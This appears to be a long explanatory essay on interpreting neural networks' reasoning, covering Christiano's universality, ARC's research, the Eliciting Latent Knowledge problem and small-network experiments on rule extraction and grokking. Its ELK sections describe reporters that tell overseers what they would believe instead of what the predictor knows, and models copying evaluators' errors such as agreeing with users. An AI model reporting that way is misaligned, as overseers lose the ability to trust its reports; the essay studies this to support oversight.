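|---|---|---|---|
| Z: bridge closed | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| X: river high | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Y: rule in force | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The program makes its inferences by imposing constraints on the entries. In the haulage model's inference, the river's level (X) and the rule (Y) together imply that the bridge is closed (Z). Whenever X and Y are both true, Z is true as well, so X and Y cannot be true together more often than X and Z are. This gives the constraint E[XY] ≤ E[XZ]. This morning's gauge reading makes X certain, so E[XY] is the probability of Y and E[XZ] is the probability of Z. If the credence in the rule is 0.98, the credence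 that the bridge is closed must be at least 0.98.

Many matrices satisfy the constraints, and the program picks the one with the largest log determinant. The determinant is a single number calculated from all the entries, and maximizing it leaves the variables roughly as uncertain and unrelated as the constraints allow. The program considers only positive semidefinite matrices, in which the square of any weighted sum of the variables has an expected value of at least zero. In the bridge example, the result for Z is 0.99, halfway between the minimum of 0.98 and certainty.

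An auditor who opened the program would see the table as an unlabelled matrix, probably with far more than three rows, and would know the meaning of only the top left entry, which is the forecast. A bridging hypothesis here is a proposal about what each row stands for. With the right labels, the constraint above follows from a familiar fact about the bridge, while with most wrong labels it would be a coincidence. But a few constraints are not enough to identify the labels, since the inequality would hold just as well if the auditor swapped those for X and Y. Changing the gauge reading to 3.1 metres would distinguish the two, because the entry for the river would fall to 0 and the one for the rule would not.

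Christiano chose this procedure partly because there is a mathematical argument that it should tend to produce accurate beliefs. But he doubts that an overseer could rely on such arguments, because finding one might be much harder than finding the program, and some successful methods of reasoning may have no clear argument in their favour. So the overseer has to learn from the program's record of success that the hidden entries can be trusted too.

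Christiano suggests how a careful Bayesian reasoner might do this. The reasoner first notices that the program predicts well. Taken alone, that is a complicated claim about a complicated program, so it has a low prior probability, and the reasoner has grounds to look for something simpler. It could accept the labels as an explanation of the constraints and treat the accuracy of the forecasts as a separate fact. Or it could suppose that the labelled matrix describes the real world, which would explain both. Christiano hopes that this second explanation will usually be simpler exactly when people would accept it on reflection. An overseer that found the right labels could report what the rows represent, making it what later work calls a direct translator.

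He called this argument speculative and said he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applied to it. The argument also has the same weakness as the bridge with two explanations, because a false but simple set of labels could fit every constraint anyone had checked.

He worried less about his last case, in which one program designs another. If a trusted program has good reasons to expect its new design to work, an overseer that already knows everything the first program believes will know those reasons. He worried more about computation that works although no one can say why.

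### Assumptions about the reasoner

A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* objected that nobody can deduce a system's beliefs from its outputs without first assuming how rational it is. Different beliefs and preferences can explain the same behaviour, as with the haulage model's choice of route, and so can mistakes. A chess program that moves its queen to a square where the opponent can take it may believe the square is safe, may want to lose, or may want to win but choose badly. In the commenter's view, an interpreter who picks one of these explanations is prescribing beliefs rather than discovering them.

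In the same discussion, Christiano explained that he does not assume there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes. He considers all reasonable ascriptions of belief at once and tolerates even silly ones, such as the claim that an addition program has beliefs about which operations please God. This claim doesn't make the overseer's task harder, because beliefs are hard to match only when the computation has done real work to make them accurate, and the addition program has done none.

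This is a reasonable answer for an overseer. An overseer that knows the square is unsafe and understands how the program chose the move does not have to decide whether the program "really" believed otherwise. But the answer is much less useful to someone writing a log, who has to enter one belief or another and will draw different lessons from a mistake, a wish to lose and a blunder. Choosing which belief to enter requires an assumption about how the program reasons, though interventions can test some of these assumptions.

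### Concepts without a short translation

Every bridging hypothesis assumes that some correspondence exists between the network's concepts and ours. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth's best guess at why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, is so much more pessimistic than he is was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, a faithful and fairly short translation exists between most human concepts and those inside a powerful AI. If it fails badly, a faithful translation might be too long to fit inside the system, and interpretability could offer only weak correlations that break down in new situations. Wentworth put the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at about 10–20%.

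Christiano's definition of universality seems to allow long translations, since the overseer can use English with compound terms of any size. But it also requires the overseer to be only slightly more powerful than the computation. A translation thousands of times longer than the program would exceed that limit, and nobody could read it. People would probably settle for a shorter one. For example, a row in the matrix might match "the bridge is closed" on 19 days out of 20 and on the other day track some condition that English has no phrase for. That label would pass most tests, but the log would be wrong on the day the network reasoned in an unfamiliar way.

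The mismatch may be worse for some concepts than for others. In a comment under Wentworth's post, a writer who appears to be Yudkowsky expects some overlap in concepts used purely to predict the natural world, and says an AI might well have distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap for concepts tied to action, and least for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand." People judge how easy something is to understand partly by the effort it takes, and a system without anything like effort may divide the cases differently or have no such category. If so, an auditor might be able to read what a system believes about a bridge but not how it assesses its own plans.

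Another commenter replied that a system that predicts people well will probably need concepts for what they value, because people use those concepts to describe and direct themselves. But these would be concepts about people, and the system might not use them when it reasons about itself.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, presented evidence that the game-playing network AlphaZero acquired human chess knowledge as it trained. They pointed out that if strong networks shared no concepts with people, even faithful explanations of their decisions would be hard to understand. Their result is evidence against a complete mismatch between the network's concepts and ours, at least in chess, but it does not show how much of the network's play depends on ideas that human players lack.

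Christiano's hope that translation won't take too much computation later became part of a research programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he now directs. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* proposes that finding an explanation of a model's behaviour should be no harder than finding and running the model. One of its examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, while the explanation for a regularity on the grid might involve a pattern of 250 cells, so an explanation can be longer than the system it explains. But if a pattern that arises by chance produces a noticeable regularity, it must arise fairly often, so a search through random patterns should find it about as quickly as it appears on the grid. ARC had found neither a clear counterexample to the proposal nor a strong argument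 for it. It also thought that finding an explanation humans can understand would be much harder than finding any explanation at all.

### Facts that may have no explanation

Some of what a network has learned may have no explanation inside the network. Given the word "Barack", the early language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The two words go together because of American history, but the model learned only that one tends to follow the other. A log can treat this as a premise from the weights without explaining it.

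Deciding which facts to accept as premises is harder. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, discusses the problem in a series of posts that ARC recommends to readers interested in objections to its plans. At the time, ARC expected to treat some logical facts as starting points too, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. That value follows from the rules, but a chess network might simply have found that it works. The danger is that "the model tells the truth" could also be treated as a starting point, when an auditor wants it explained.

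A good explanation of the world can also be a wrong account of a network's reasoning, because it goes deeper than the network did. Matolcsi imagines a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. A program that looked for the best explanation might derive both facts from gravity, using a lot of computation. A reason log would then list gravity as a premise, even though the model never used it.

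ARC changed its answer in 2026 and now holds that everything that happens in a purely computational system has an explanation. It accepts unexplained regularities only in data from the outside world. The value of the queen therefore needs explaining after all. An analyst should be able to calculate how much losing the queen reduces the chess network's chance of winning from the network, its opponent and the rules, and more accurately than by playing out many games. For facts about the world, ARC prefers the simplest ones that account for the model's success. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but "the model behaves well when asked to" is about as complicated as the model, so it would be a poor choice of fact to leave unexplained.

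In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says that all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable for neural networks below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems overtake its researchers. The field also has no agreed standard for success. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

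ARC's own standard, set out in *Competing with sampling* (late 2025), is to predict a network's outputs better than by running it on random inputs and counting the results. ARC says that earlier public accounts of its work, including Matolcsi's, miss much of what is now central to it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) meets this standard for wide networks with random weights, before any training. ARC received funding from the UK AI Security Institute for that work. Trained networks are harder, and Christiano acknowledged in 2026 that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest ones.

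Even complete success would not produce a reason log. Christiano said that an explanation of a chess network would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a person, and that the word "trying" would never appear in its output. If the network stopped trying to win, the analyst would see only a lower estimate of its chances. For the haulage model, such an explanation might give the probability that the reply would change to "on time" if the river were at 3.1 metres, without any statement that the bridge is closed.

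## Why training a translator on human-checked answers can fail

An auditor who can't work out what a network's states mean could train a second model to translate them. People would train it using questions whose answers they can check, and hope that it also translates correctly on questions whose answers they can't. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, looked for a version that would work whatever the network had learned, but did not find one. The problem they named, ELK, is how to get a model to report what it knows about facts its trainers can't observe.

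Christiano had earlier called such facts inaccessible information. Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, illustrates the idea with imaginary people who have machine learning but not Newton's laws. They train a model to predict where the planets will appear, and check each prediction against the sky. But if they also want the model to describe the laws of motion, they have nothing to check the description against. They can only reward descriptions that are short and sound plausible.

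Suppose L(x, y) is the loss, or penalty, that the trainers assign to answer y on input x. The trainers must be able to calculate L, so it can depend only on things they can check. A model could then get a perfect score by finding, for each x, the y that makes L smallest. Christiano called this the instrumental policy. It gives the right answer to questions that people can settle, but on other questions it gives whatever answer the trainers would rate highest, whether or not it is true.

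One commenter on Flint's post doubted that the model would have discovered Newton's laws, since people in ancient times could predict the positions of the stars without them. A model may predict well without having learned such laws. ELK concerns cases where the model does have the information.

### The vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that holds a diamond. A camera films the room, and an AI system operates many locks and other devices to keep thieves out. The system relies on a predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system uses it to evaluate many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Often the video looks good because the diamond is safe, but it could also look good because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

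The predictor probably has the information people need in these cases, because it had to take the tampering into account to predict the video. So the trainers attach a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the reporter answers no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work. The trainers collect situations simple enough for a person to be sure what happened, and reward the reporter for matching the person's answers.

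### Two reporters with the same score

To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Inference means setting the observed variables to their known values and calculating the probabilities of the rest.

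In a made-up case, both nets have two yes-or-no variables, "a thief takes the diamond" and "the camera shows a diamond", with an arrow from the first to the second. The opening video shows a thief at the door. In both nets, the probability of a theft is 0.9, and the camera is certain to show the diamond if nobody takes it. But the planned actions will corrupt the camera's memory and freeze the picture, through a property of transistors that the human doesn't know about. The probability that the camera still shows a diamond after a theft is 0.99 in the predictor's net and 0.01 in the human's net.

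The predictor calculates

P(diamond on camera) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.991.

It therefore predicts a video with a diamond in it, while its credence in a theft is 0.9. The human watches the predicted video and reasons backwards with Bayes' theorem:

P(theft | diamond on camera) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.08.

The human concludes that the diamond is probably still there.

A reporter could answer from the predictor's net or the human's. The direct translator reads the predictor's 0.9 credence in a theft and answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator repeats the human's calculation, using only the actions and the predicted video, and answers that the diamond is in the room. The direct translator may also need a bridging hypothesis to connect the predictor's concepts to the human's. For example, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, while the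 human thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".

The table shows how both reporters answer "Is the diamond in the room?"

| Situation | In training? | True answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it, and the camera shows an empty pedestal. | yes | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and hangs a photograph in front of the camera, but the edge is visible. | yes | no | no | no |
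| A thief takes it, and the frozen camera still shows it. | no | no | no | yes |

Neither reporter makes any errors in training, and ten thousand more examples like the first three would not separate them, so training might produce either one. Training would favour the simulator if the people who supply the answers made mistakes. For example, if they got one answer in a hundred wrong, a simulator that reproduced their mistakes would still have a training error of zero, while the translator would have an error of 1%.

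Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets as a test case and don't assume that real networks work this way. They expect a real predictor to be a messy mixture of shortcuts, correlations, deductions and other methods. But a predictor could do some of its reasoning with a Bayes net, and a training method meant to work for any predictor has to work for that one. They also doubt that messiness would make an honest reporter easier to train.

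### Penalties and their counterexamples

The report is structured as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible predictor for which the method fails. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to submit proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000 in prizes. A proposal could win a prize by getting past the counterexamples ARC had already listed, without solving the problem. ARC's *ELK prize results* sets out the main families of proposals, with a counterexample to each.

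To get better answers for training, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool someone watching the video, and then tell the trainers what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the watcher checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the watcher would give the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all hundred, would match the operator's answers and still miss the attack through the transistors.

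Other proposals change what training rewards, for example by adding a penalty for size. The human simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, while the direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's variables to the human's. If the human's model takes 50 million numbers to describe and the mapping takes 5 million, the penalty favours the translator. But the mapping can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the human's model. If the predictor models the room atom by atom, the mapping might need 200 million numbers, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

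Penalizing computation is more promising. The simulator has to do inference in the human's net to answer a question, whereas the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. The penalty can fail if the training questions need only easy inference and the predictor has so many variables that looking up an answer takes a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would prevent this failure.

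Some entrants proposed detecting the simulator by testing whether it could be used for other tasks. Since it contains a model of the human, another program should be able to adapt it to predict human behaviour, such as how people answer when they are unsure. Training could penalize any reporter that helps with such predictions. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a simulator with scrambled inner workings, which gives the same answers but is hard to adapt to another task. Scrambling makes the simulator bigger and slower, but if translation is much harder than simulation, the scrambled simulator still takes less computation than a translator.

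Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across situations. In a series of thefts, for example, a screen showing a picture of the diamond might go up in front of the camera twice as fast each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator reports the diamond missing in the first nine and safe in the tenth. Training could penalize such jumps between situations in which the predictor's activations are close together. But if the predictor stores its conclusions as something like sentences, adding "not" changes the activations slightly and the meaning completely, so a direct translator's answers would jump too. More general consistency checks could also fail, because a reporter might learn to produce answers that pass whatever checks people can apply.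 Christiano and colleagues considered this last argument far from conclusive.

In one prize-winning proposal, by Abram Demski, trainers would intervene on the predictor by making the smallest change to its state that leads the reporter to say the diamond is gone. They would then rerun the later computation and ask other questions, such as where the thief is now. If the reporter is reading the predictor's real beliefs, its new answers should be consistent with each other. ARC imagined a reporter that treats one part of the predictor's state as a signal. If the trainers' change alters that signal, the reporter interprets it as an instruction to imagine that the diamond is gone, and answers as a person would on that assumption. Altering the signal may be a smaller change than altering the real belief, so the trainers' method would choose it, and the answers would look sensible even though the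 reporter wasn't reading the predictor's real beliefs.

### Making the teacher's answers come out true

A reporter can faithfully apply a dictionary that matches words to parts of the predictor and still be wrong, if the dictionary is wrong. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which fixes what its words refer to. Any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation. If the teacher's answers are the only evidence, training pushes the reporter toward a dictionary that makes those answers true, and many wrong dictionaries might do this.

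Some reporters would fit the teacher's answers by accident. Suppose the teacher has given 20 yes-or-no answers, and the predictor has 10 million internal features that are unrelated to the diamond and behave like independent coin tosses. Each feature has a chance of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, of matching every answer, so about ten of them will. A reporter that took any one of these to mean "the diamond is in the room" would match all 20 answers. With 40 answers, the expected number of accidental matches falls to about 0.00001, so more data helps here.

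More training data would not fix a reporter that consistently matches words to the wrong states in the predictor. If the predictor models people as well as objects, it may have a state for "the person watching will believe that the diamond is in the room". A reporter could always use this state to answer questions about the diamond. Its answers would reflect something the predictor really represents and would match a careful teacher's on every training question, but when the camera freezes, it would give the same answer as the human simulator. Another reporter might first predict the teacher's answer, then search for an interpretation of the activations that makes that answer true.

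*ELK Thought Dump* compares the problem to one in philosophy, where a "radical interpreter" does not yet understand a language but has all the facts needed to work out what it means. Such an interpreter could be told where the diamond is, if that helped. Trainers who use the method above don't have this information in the cases that matter. Instead, they could ask interpretability researchers to judge what parts of the predictor represent, then train the reporter on those judgements. Training would then push the reporter to use the predictor's structure, though the reporter might also learn the researchers' systematic errors.

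Even the diamond's real location would not always be the right training target. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which gives the value the model considers most probable. If the predictor wrongly concludes that the diamond is gone, its honest answer to "Is the diamond there?" is "no", and a trainer who rewards only correct answers will penalize it. An auditor who wants a record of the predictor's reasoning needs the honest answer, because it reveals the mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two kinds of answer are the same for a sufficiently capable model in suitable environments, if the model has enough information to guess correctly.

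### What training might produce in practice

These counterexamples only have to describe predictors that could exist. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method which works on today's models might fail, with little warning, soon after models become more capable than people. The standard shows which methods lack a guarantee, but not how often they would fail.

Friedl and colleagues turn the central argument into two theorems, using causal diagrams that include the model's decisions and rewards. The theorems concern models that would choose the best available answers, judged by their own goals, however the environment changed. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every such model will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce a model that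 simulates the evaluator, provided the method does not favour one model over another when both do equally well in training. The second theorem therefore does not cover methods that favour some internal workings over others. The proofs also assume that the model and its developers use the same set of variables, so they leave out the further difficulty of matching a network's concepts to human ones.

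Real networks do not always copy their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models corrected some of the errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training tends to favour simple patterns, and that the intended task may be simpler for a model to learn than its teacher's scattered errors. If so, the model is most likely to copy errors that follow a simple pattern, such as always agreeing with the user.

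Harris and colleagues tested a possible remedy on a small language model trained to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. In training, the model received some reward for agreeing with wrong answers, and a label told it how easily swayed the judge was. In the final test, the label described a judge who could not be swayed at all, which was stricter than any judge in training. The rate at which the model wrongly accepted an answer averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after the same training without labels. The model learned to use the label well in only six of the nine training runs.

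The Alignment Research Center considered a similar idea in 2022 and objected that a model might learn to imitate the judges it had seen and behave badly when given a label that belonged to no real judge. Six successful runs suggest that this need not happen. However, the model was answering simple sums from its own knowledge, not reading another network's activations, and people could check everything in the experiment. Experiments on models trained to give wrong answers come closer to the case of the vault.

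ARC did not expect training to produce the human simulator in every setting. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which it published in late 2022, describes a toy grid world where a robot can push rocks and a diamond around in front of two cameras. ARC saw very little reason to think the simulator would be easier to learn than the translator in such a small world, and expected ordinary training to work.

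### From asking questions to checking reasons

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. ARC says in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* that it has since dropped most of the approaches in the report. The 2022 post on anomaly detection proposes a method that needs no reporter. Researchers would collect cases in which the diamond really stays in the vault and explain, in terms of the predictor's weights, why the predictor expects a diamond on camera. In a predictor that models physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. On a new input, they would test whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason, and the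 test should raise an alarm. An auditor would still need a translation to find out what had happened.

A failure of this method is hard to define. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still holds. But if "the predictor knows that the diamond is gone" just means that the usual explanation no longer holds, no counterexample is possible and the method succeeds by definition. Its supporters would then need to argue separately that this definition matches what people mean by knowledge.

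By 2026 an ARC researcher reported that nobody had managed to state the hope behind anomaly detection as a precise mathematical conjecture. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but the work was mostly on hold while they tried to explain why models perform well. Christiano, who returned that year, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he would spend most of the next six months finding such explanations and using them to detect misalignment.

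The scrambled simulator remains a concern in this newer work. If someone could disguise a network's workings completely, studying the finished weights would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms, before anything can disguise it. The ARC researcher called this part of the plan half-baked, and said that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

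## Experiments on small networks whose facts and rules are known

An auditor who extracts the statement "the bridge is closed" from a large language model has no complete list of the facts and rules in its training data to check it against. An experimenter who writes the training data for a small network does have such a list. For example, Ramsey, Stich and Garon knew exactly which propositions Network A had learned, though they studied how it stored them and not how it might combine them. An experimenter can also retrain a small network many times and intervene on any part of it. Interventions are needed because a network can fit data that follows a rule without using the rule, so knowing the facts and rules isn't enough to show how the network got its answers.

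### From weights to rules

Researchers were extracting rules from networks long before large language models existed. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, took approximate rules from biology, built a network whose units matched the conditions in those rules, trained it on examples, and converted the trained network back into rules. One task was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that start a gene's expression.

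Each unit in such a network adds up the weights of its active inputs and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. The method assumes that units are almost fully on or off, and that each one keeps roughly the meaning it had before training. It then works as follows:

1. Group the inputs that have similar weights, and give every input in a group the group's average weight.
2. Remove any group that makes no difference to whether the unit switches on.
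3. Keep the remaining weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
4. Write each unit as a rule and simplify it.

Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with seven inputs, three with an average weight of 6.1 and four with an average of 1.1. If its threshold is 11, two of the heavier inputs are enough to switch it on, since 6.1 + 6.1 = 12.2. One heavier input and all four lighter ones add up to only 10.5. The lighter inputs therefore never matter, and the unit can be written as the rule "if at least 2 of these 3 conditions hold", which is called an M-of-N rule.

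Another of their units has a threshold of 10, four conditions with weight 5.1 and three with weight 3.5. It switches on if two conditions from the first group hold, or one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. Expressing this with ordinary rules of the form "if A and B" would take 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules. An older method that searched for such combinations extracted 322 rules from the promoter networks. One of these networks, which had about 3,000 links, yielded nine M-of-N rules.

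The shorter rules are easier to read, but averaging and removing weights can change the unit's behaviour. Towell and Shavlik therefore measured fidelity, the share of examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer. On the training examples, fidelity was 99% for promoters and 93% for a second DNA task. But on the promoter examples that the network got wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time. Because that task has only two possible answers, the rules were right on the other 90%. This would please a biologist looking for good rules but mislead an auditor trying to find out why the network made its mistakes.

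The same thing happened on puzzles with known solutions. In one, the network had to pick out the figures that had exactly two of six listed features. Towell and Shavlik started the network with a corrupted version of the solution and trained it on a sample. Whenever the extracted M-of-N rules classified all 432 figures correctly, they were the true solution. The rules usually became fully accurate with fewer training examples than the network needed, because the extraction had removed weak links that fitted chance patterns in the sample. In those cases the rules were an inaccurate description of the network, which still misclassified some figures.

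### Rules that hold for every input

High fidelity on one set of examples says little about the next set, so later researchers looked for proofs that cover every possible input. They often used Datalog, a language of if-then rules with variables, such as

knows(x, z) ← worked_with(x, y) ∧ worked_with(y, z),

which means that x knows z if x has worked with some y who has worked with z. The networks in this research take a set of facts and predict further ones. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, call extracted rules sound if the network always predicts whatever the rules derive, and complete if the rules always derive whatever the network predicts.

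They applied these definitions to Neural-LP, a model that other researchers had designed to learn such rules, and proved that for some Neural-LP models, no set of Datalog rules is both sound and complete. This is because the models can count. Suppose a model adds 0.5 for each colleague two people have in common, and predicts that they know each other if the total is above 0.75. If Ann and Dee have only Bob in common, the total is 0.5 and the model makes no prediction. If they also have Carl in common, the total is 1.0 and the model predicts that Ann knows Dee. A standard Datalog rule can check only whether there is at least one such colleague, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

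Keeping only rules strong enough to pass the model's threshold on their own ensured soundness but not completeness. These rules often recovered less than 3% of the model's predictions on benchmarks from two sources, and typically 5–30% on benchmarks from a third. Tena Cucala and colleagues then changed the model to use the largest single contribution instead of the sum. Rules extracted from the new version are always sound and complete for it, and it performed about as well as the original on the benchmarks.

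Graph neural networks, which update each entity's numbers using those of its neighbours, raise similar problems. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) reports experiments on networks that add up the contributions of neighbours. After unrestricted training, the networks had no sound Datalog rules, even when the training data came from rules that Datalog can express. Restricting the training could make rules extractable, but with some loss of performance. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks that average over neighbours, and shows how to build a sound rule from a single prediction. The rule may need conditions such as "and has at most two neighbours of this kind", because an extra neighbour can lower an average.

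These guarantees apply only to outputs. One network might infer from the river's level that the bridge is closed, and from the closure that the truck will be late, while another infers the delay directly from the river's level. The same rules could be sound and complete for both networks, but their reason logs should differ.

### Combining two stored facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) looked inside transformers for the intermediate step in combining two facts. In their example, a network that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife is born in" with "1964". The intermediate step is to identify Michelle, the bridge entity, whom the prompt doesn't name.

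The training data consisted of random facts about 2,000 made-up entities, 20 for each, or 40,000 in all. Wang and colleagues reserved 5% of these facts, which the network saw only individually during training. They combined the other 95% in pairs and also trained the network on some of the resulting conclusions, about seven for each single fact. They then tested it on questions that combined facts from the 95% in new pairs, and on questions that combined reserved facts.

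After about 14,000 training steps, an eight-layer transformer answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on the new pairs of ordinary facts had never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training it for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on these pairs rose to nearly 100%. Such a long-delayed improvement is called grokking. Accuracy on pairs of reserved facts did not improve, even after 2 million steps.

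The network was examined with two tools. The logit lens applies the network's final output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, which shows the token to which that activation gives the highest score. The second tool, an intervention, replaces an activation with the one from a question that differs by a single token.

After grokking, the lower layers look up the first fact and store the bridge entity (Michelle) in layer 5, at the position of the first relation ("wife"). The upper layers combine it with the second relation ("born in") to look up the answer. A set of connected components that carries out a computation like this is called a circuit. The logit lens found the bridge entity at that position throughout training, but replacing the layer-5 activation there had little effect on the answer before grokking and a much larger effect afterwards. So early in training, the network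 represented Michelle but probably gave a memorized answer that didn't depend on her. A log based only on the logit lens would have included the right intermediate conclusion but a false link from it to the answer.

Wang and colleagues explain grokking by how much the network has to store. Memorizing everything means storing 40,000 facts and roughly 274,000 conclusions, whereas deriving the conclusions requires storing at most two copies of the facts, or 80,000 items. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, grokking came sooner when the researchers strengthened the penalty or increased the number of conclusions per fact.

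The second copy also explains the failure on reserved facts. A two-step question needs the first fact in the lower layers and the second fact in the upper layers. No training question used a reserved fact as its second step, so nothing in training led the network to store reserved facts in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues found the correct bridge entity in layer 5 on the failed questions. A reason log could have shown exactly where the inference failed.

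The network did better at comparison, where it learned values such as people's ages and had to pick the younger of two people. After grokking, it could do this for reserved facts too. It looked up both values at the same time in the lower layers and compared them in the upper ones, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

In a harder version, Wang and colleagues completely withheld some entities' values and gave the network only comparisons between those entities and others. The network answered 99.3% of the test questions correctly, and it had inferred most of the missing values during training. A log of one later answer would list such a value as a premise from the weights, without showing how the network had inferred it.

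Later studies have trained networks to combine reserved facts, though not always in the expected steps. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added training questions that give a bridge entity and have that same entity as the answer. This made the new combinations work, but the simplified one-layer model analysed in the study used a shortcut with no separate first and second step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the original failure to upper layers that specialize in converting one representation into another. Its remedy is a looped network, which runs the same layers repeatedly, so that a fact learned for the first step is also available for the second. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tests looped networks on chains longer than any in training.

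Grokking is an unreliable sign of step-by-step inference. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a network can grok without using the circuit that recovers the bridge entity (the intermediate conclusion), and can acquire that circuit without grokking. An experimenter who sees accuracy on new combinations jump to 100% still has to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses the bridge entity.

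### Working backwards through a tree

Wang's questions need only two facts, but Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied longer chains in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, using trees with 16 numbered nodes. The input lists the tree's edges in shuffled order, then gives a goal and the root, and the network has to output the path from the root to the goal. It has to determine which branch leads to the goal before it outputs the first step. A six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters, trained on 150,000 trees, output the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

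The network works backwards from the goal. Suppose the path is 1 → 4 → 9 → 13. The first layer copies each parent's number to the position of its child, so the position for 13 also contains 9. The second layer looks up 13 and writes its parent, 9, at the end of the input, where the network will produce its answer. The third layer adds 4, and the fourth adds 1, the root. The network can then output 4 as the first step. With six layers, it can follow at most five edges this way.

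To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a layer's attention output with its output for a different tree, chosen so that the layer should write the same node in both cases if the account is right. If the layer had also passed on other information that the answer depended on, the swap would have lowered performance. Performance stayed close to normal for paths of up to five edges. This is stronger evidence than changing a state and seeing the answer change, because it tests what the state represents as well as whether it affects the answer.

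On longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores these partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise use, such as commas. A probe could read the partial paths from those positions with an F1 score of about 93 out of 100 (F1 combines the rates of false and missed detections). Replacing the activations there had no effect for short paths but a large effect for paths of more than five edges. An auditor might well not look for intermediate conclusions at such positions.

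The last two layers also use a rule of thumb that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. This often helps when the goal is far away, but it is a guess about which branch is right, and a log would have to distinguish it from a deduction. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that list edges from the leaves up to the root, so the network may store partial paths elsewhere when the edges are listed in a different order.

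### High accuracy without the rules

A score of 99.7% on new trees would not have established any of this without the interventions. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed how misleading such a score can be in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). Their problems list facts and rules, such as "if smart and cautious, sad", and ask whether a further statement follows. The longest chains have six steps. They first set the weights of BERT, an early transformer language model, by hand to show that it could solve every problem of this kind, with each layer after the first applying the rules once more. They then trained BERT on examples to see whether it would learn to do the same.

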